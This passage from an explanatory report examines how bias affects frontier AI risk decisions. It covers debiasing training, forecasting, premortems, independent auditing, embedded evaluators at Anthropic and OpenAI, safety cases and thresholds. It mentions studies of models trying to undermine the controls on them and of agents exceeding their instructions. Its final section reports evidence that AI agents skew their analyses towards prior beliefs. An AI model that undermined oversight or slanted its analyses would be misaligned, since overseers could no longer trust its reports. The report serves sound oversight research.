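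Analysts and students both thought they were less biased than the average person, and they believed this only slightly less strongly after the training. Their beliefs about their own bias were unrelated to the bias they showed on the test. A lab or ministry that offers training only to people who think they need it may therefore miss many others who need it.

The wider literature has the same gaps. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that had properly tested whether the benefits lasted at least two weeks, and only one that had tested whether they carried over to different tasks. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, but the participants were students.

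Longer courses may do more. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a college course and found that it reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The improvement lasted at least 16 months after the course ended. Very short exercises can have no effect. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, found no improvement in either outcome across two studies.

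### Forecasting training and feedback

The best evidence on improving real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, wars and treaties, most of which would be settled within months. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training that taught them to start from how often similar things had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

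The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one forecast is

(forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that trained volunteers' scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years. If untrained volunteers averaged 0.20, trained volunteers would average about 0.18 to 0.19. The gain is small, but the training was very short and its effect lasted through each year's tournament.

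Scoring also gives forecasters feedback, which works best when it is quick and frequent. American weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and their probability forecasts tend to be accurate. Finance chiefs who forecast the stock market a year ahead became only slightly less overconfident after being wrong.

### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise for a team about to carry out a plan. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and to write down why. The team then compares reasons and revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method partly to make it easier for people to voice doubts, since finding problems becomes the task instead of an act of disloyalty.

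Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or listing its advantages and disadvantages did. The experiment didn't show that their confidence became more accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and a premortem could make someone who already overrates a danger even less accurate.

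An earlier experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) helps explain why premortems work. People gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. The researchers didn't check whether the explanations were right. A premortem on an AI release could produce a useful list of things to test, but a team shouldn't treat a detailed story of failure as evidence that failure is likely.

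### Which methods have the best evidence?

The table ranks the methods by how good the evidence is that they work at all, not by how large their effects are.

| Rank | Method | Best evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting training | Random assignment in four years of tournaments, scored against real events | Small gains, on questions settled within months |
| 2 | Training by game, video or class | Dozens of randomised trials, with some effects lasting months | Little evidence that people apply it to new tasks |
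| 3 | Considering the opposite | Controlled experiments on how people judge evidence | Mostly immediate effects |
| 4 | Listing reasons, mental contrasting or raising the sense of control | A handful of experiments on health tests | Little evidence on what people do with the result |
| 5 | Self-affirmation | Many experiments with conflicting results | Almost no effect on political beliefs |
| 6 | Premortem | One experiment with a flu plan | Measured confidence, not accuracy |
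| 7 | Softer moral framing | A proposal | Untested |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Self-affirmation has far more studies behind it than mental contrasting, but also more failures, and researchers have not tested mental contrasting as stringently.

Mental contrasting and the premortem push people towards concern, so they are useful only if one already knows that those people are too optimistic. Forecasting training and considering the opposite can correct errors in either direction, which makes them better suited to AI risk, where the two sides disagree about who is biased.

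### When nobody can score the forecast

The two best-supported methods work largely by letting people practise and learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do with a one-off catastrophe such as human extinction. Sellier and colleagues attribute the success of their games largely to personal feedback and practice, and forecasters learn from being wrong.

Scoring forecasts can reward a complacent forecaster over an accurate one. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 5%, and a careful forecaster says 5% while a complacent one says 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, which is 95% likely, the complacent forecaster gets the better score (a squared error of 0.0001 against 0.0025). Even after twenty independent risks like this, there is a 36% chance that no disaster has happened and the complacent forecaster is still ahead. If the disaster is extinction, the careful forecaster can never get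 the better score, because nobody would survive to calculate it.

Considering the opposite and the premortem don't depend on knowing how a decision turned out, so they lose less of their effectiveness when applied to frontier AI risk. Listing reasons may lose more than it seems, since it helped only with treatable medical conditions. It might make a lab head more willing to test for a fault that engineers can fix, but no more willing to look for one that they can't.

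No published trial appears to have tested any of these methods on AI developers or on the officials who oversee them. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest some that would be easy to try. One is to require development teams to write down several potential risks before choosing which safety measures to work on, so that they don't stop at the first danger that comes to mind. Another is to let people draw repeated samples from a range of possible AI futures, because similar exercises have improved judgements of probability in experiments.

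A lab could also ask its staff to forecast outcomes it will learn within weeks, such as whether a new model will fail a particular safety test or how many times agents will exceed their instructions. If it first trained a randomly chosen half of the staff, comparing the two groups' scores would show whether the training improves their judgment of their own systems. Better scores wouldn't establish that their estimates of extinction risk had improved, because short-term accuracy was only weakly related to those estimates in the 2022 tournament.

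## Which institutional rules keep bad news in front of decision-makers?

Training works only if people remember to use it, and the national risk analysts still thought they needed it less than others did. A rule can work even if nobody notices their own bias, because it settles in advance who looks for problems, who hears about them and what happens next. The people who write it don't yet know whose project will suffer, so they have less reason to write it to favor a comfortable answer. But the rule has to be hard to drop later. In Bénabou's model, teams promise to protect dissenters, then break the promise once the bad news arrives.

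### Auditors the plant doesn't choose

The strongest evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

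- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

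The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much the central pool or the random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The auditors were also mostly lying, not deceiving themselves. The remedy should still work at least partly against sincere bias, because someone with no stake in the answer has less reason to lie or to deceive themselves.

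More frequent inspections aren't enough if violations have no consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, in which the same team and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants, but the regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme violators, which its inspectors were already good at finding.

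### Starting from the record of similar projects

Transport planners have tried a rule for forecasts. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated with actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for rail. The researchers thought planners had deliberately understated costs to get projects approved, though optimism could produce the same figures.

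The proposed remedy was the outside view, which means estimating an outcome from the record of similar past cases instead of from the details of one's own plan. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI turned such records into a table of adjustments for Britain's transport ministry. The table applies to every planner, so none has to admit to optimism. A railway planner must add 40% to her cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% to cut the chance of an overrun to one in five.

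The evidence that reference class forecasting improves forecasts is stronger than the evidence that it reduces overruns. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on data from real projects, and it predicted both cost and duration better than the usual methods. But raising a railway's budget from £100 million to £157 million shrinks the overrun on paper even if the railway costs the same to build, and a manager who knows about the extra £57 million may find ways to spend it. Britain also introduced the adjustments nationally, which left no comparison group. The clearer benefit is that a minister sees the £157 million estimate before deciding whether to build.

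A lab can look up how often its own tests have missed something, though not how often superhuman AI has caused extinction. If three of its last ten models passed their safety tests and then failed seriously in use, the team releasing the eleventh should start from roughly a 30% chance that it will do the same, and explain any lower figure.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

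The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

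This makes speaking up safer than staying silent, the reverse of most employees' position. It also bypasses the chain of managers who might soften the news. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports, so the scheme clearly gets people to talk. No controlled experiment has tested how many accidents it prevented, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and warning systems. The reports also can't be used to estimate how common a mistake is, because people choose which mistakes to report.

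### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun doing this with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff were involved and that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions. Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

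OpenAI set out its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms that differ between them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

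The table compares these arrangements with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | A central pool | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing |
| Who sees the full findings | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI and a safety committee of its foundation's board |
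| What the public sees | Not the aim of the reform | Conclusions, with some evidence removed | A report with possible redactions and nothing on unreleased models |
| What bad findings trigger | Possible penalties | Whatever Anthropic decides | Whatever OpenAI decides |

Of the ways an evaluator can depend on a lab, the labs have dealt best with payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. But evaluators also need access, and a lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers back. Under Gujarat's reformed system, by contrast, a plant couldn't replace its auditor. Goodfire's position looks even weaker, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement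 resembled contract work.

Publication rights matter as much as access, and reviewers who are shown more may be allowed to publish less of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in October under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own internal report. METR's team saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern in a race, but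 outsiders can't check whether it justified each deletion.

Apollo has negotiated some protection against selective editing by OpenAI. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights make it harder to hide that evidence is missing, although the public still won't see that evidence.

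The rules on talking to staff are further from what aviation does. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Still, an engineer with bad news about her manager's project would have to let the company know she was talking to Apollo, which NASA's scheme was designed to avoid.

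The biggest difference from Gujarat may be that nobody has agreed what to measure for frontier AI risk. Engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so she wants them to publish the evidence itself. An assessor's verdict on loss of control depends partly on judgement, and readers can't tell how much without seeing the evidence.

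GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. Continuous access would make it harder for a lab to control what assessors see by choosing when a six-week visit starts. But the lab might still choose its assessor. To prevent this, an industry levy could pay several qualified organisations, and a public body could assign them to labs by lot. If there are too few qualified evaluators for a lottery, a fixed rotation would still stop a lab from dropping a critic.

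### Safety cases and people paid to attack them

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one makes a lab state its reasons, so others can find the gaps. But the writer's task is to argue that the system is safe, not to find out whether it is, and she may come to believe her own argument. In Spamann's study, it took only an hour or so for law students to believe the side they argued.

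In 2006 a British air force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

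Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that AI developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They recommend challengers, both inside and outside the company, whose stated job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Their figures also show how little bias it takes to ruin a safety case. They examined a fragment of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks, made up of seven parts that all had to hold. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is

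confidence in the whole = (confidence in each part)⁷

Being 95% confident in the conclusion of a seven-part argument requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the evidence supports only 95% confidence in each, the whole argument has a 70% chance of holding. A writer who leans slightly towards the reassuring answer on all seven parts would hardly notice doing so. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent arguments for the same conclusion would be less fragile.

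METR has already acted as a challenger. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

There is less evidence on whether a challenger improves the final decision. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people came up with more original ideas when someone in the group sincerely disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. That is a reason to choose an outsider who already has doubts rather than a colleague assigned to the role. A challenger will also tend to believe her own case, just as the developer does, so the person who decides on a release should have written neither the safety case nor the critique of it.

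### Thresholds, and the temptation not to reach them

Several labs have promised that if a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, they will add specified safeguards before going further. Setting the threshold in advance limits rationalising. Otherwise, a team that finds a worrying ability can decide then that it isn't so worrying, much as engineers before the *Challenger* launch compared each damaged seal with damage they had already accepted.

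But a threshold also gives people a reason to report figures just under it, as with the false readings in Gujarat. An honest measurement can also fall just under a threshold. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

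Although none of this proves that anyone skewed an estimate, it shows why a lab should publish its estimate and the uncertainty around it, not only whether the estimate is above or below the threshold. A lab could also act when there is, say, a one-in-four chance that a model has crossed the threshold, instead of waiting until crossing is more likely than not.

A threshold that triggers a long delay can also discourage testing, just as people became less willing to learn their diabetes risk when a bad result meant seeing a doctor. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, which would mean a three-month delay. If the lab may release untested models, testing adds 0.6 months of delay on average. If the lab must treat every untested model as over the threshold, testing cuts the average delay from three months to 0.6, which gives the lab a reason to test.

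When testing is compulsory, a lab manager still has an incentive to choose a weak test that the model will pass, since a dangerous ability can stay hidden if the testers give the model too little time or too few tools. Someone other than the lab therefore needs to set the minimum effort and repeat some of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

The same applies to stopping rules. If OpenAI had published its restart conditions before its first pause in 2026, outsiders could have checked whether it met them.

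### Do AI advisers help?

A lab that asks an AI system to weigh the evidence, in order to avoid human bias, can still get estimates that lean one way. The system has no share options and doesn't dread bad news, but it has learned from human writing and from human judgements of its answers.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models to estimate the chance that something would go well and, separately, the chance that it would not. Across 60 everyday, business and policy scenarios, they scored each model like this:

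score = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

They called a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. Two of Anthropic's models had negative ones.

That label is doubtful because the score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model scores +15 whether it gives success 70% and failure 45% or the reverse. An extremely optimistic model that always gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero. The results show that most of the models gave inconsistent answers, perhaps by overrating whichever outcome the question named, but they don't show a bias towards good news.

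The practical lessons are better supported. The contradiction disappeared when the scenario stated how often such events happen, which is another reason to give an adviser the record of similar cases. Warning a model was less effective. Telling GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, compared with its score of 10.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents the kind of open-ended analysis that a lab might delegate. In one task, each agent received 20,000 invented medical records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every run, but the exposure was labeled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination, or simply "X". The correct analysis showed harm, but an agent could get a result of no harm by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure. Yang ran similar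 tests on election fraud and the odds of an invasion, for 1,800 runs in all. In all three areas, agents answered yes most often when the label fit what they had already rated as likely, and least often when it went against it.

Part of this is sensible, for the reason Tappin and colleagues gave about human readers. An analyst who already knows that alcohol causes throat cancer needs less convincing. But some agents searched longer or chose different methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. Yang treats this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, by which he means protecting a prior belief rather than reaching a conclusion the agent wants. Tighter instructions reduced the differences but did not remove them.

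Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities in safety cases. A panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but averaging won't cancel an error that most of the models share. If the panel includes the lab's own model, that model may also be evaluating a system trained in much the same way as itself.

One advantage of AI advisers over human ones is that a lab can run them again with no memory of the first attempt. It could give one copy the actual results of a safety test and another copy the same results with the labels for "safe" and "dangerous" behaviour swapped. If the first copy finds the evidence of safety convincing but the second finds equally strong evidence of danger weak, the lab has evidence, before relying on the adviser, that it is biased towards concluding that systems are safe.
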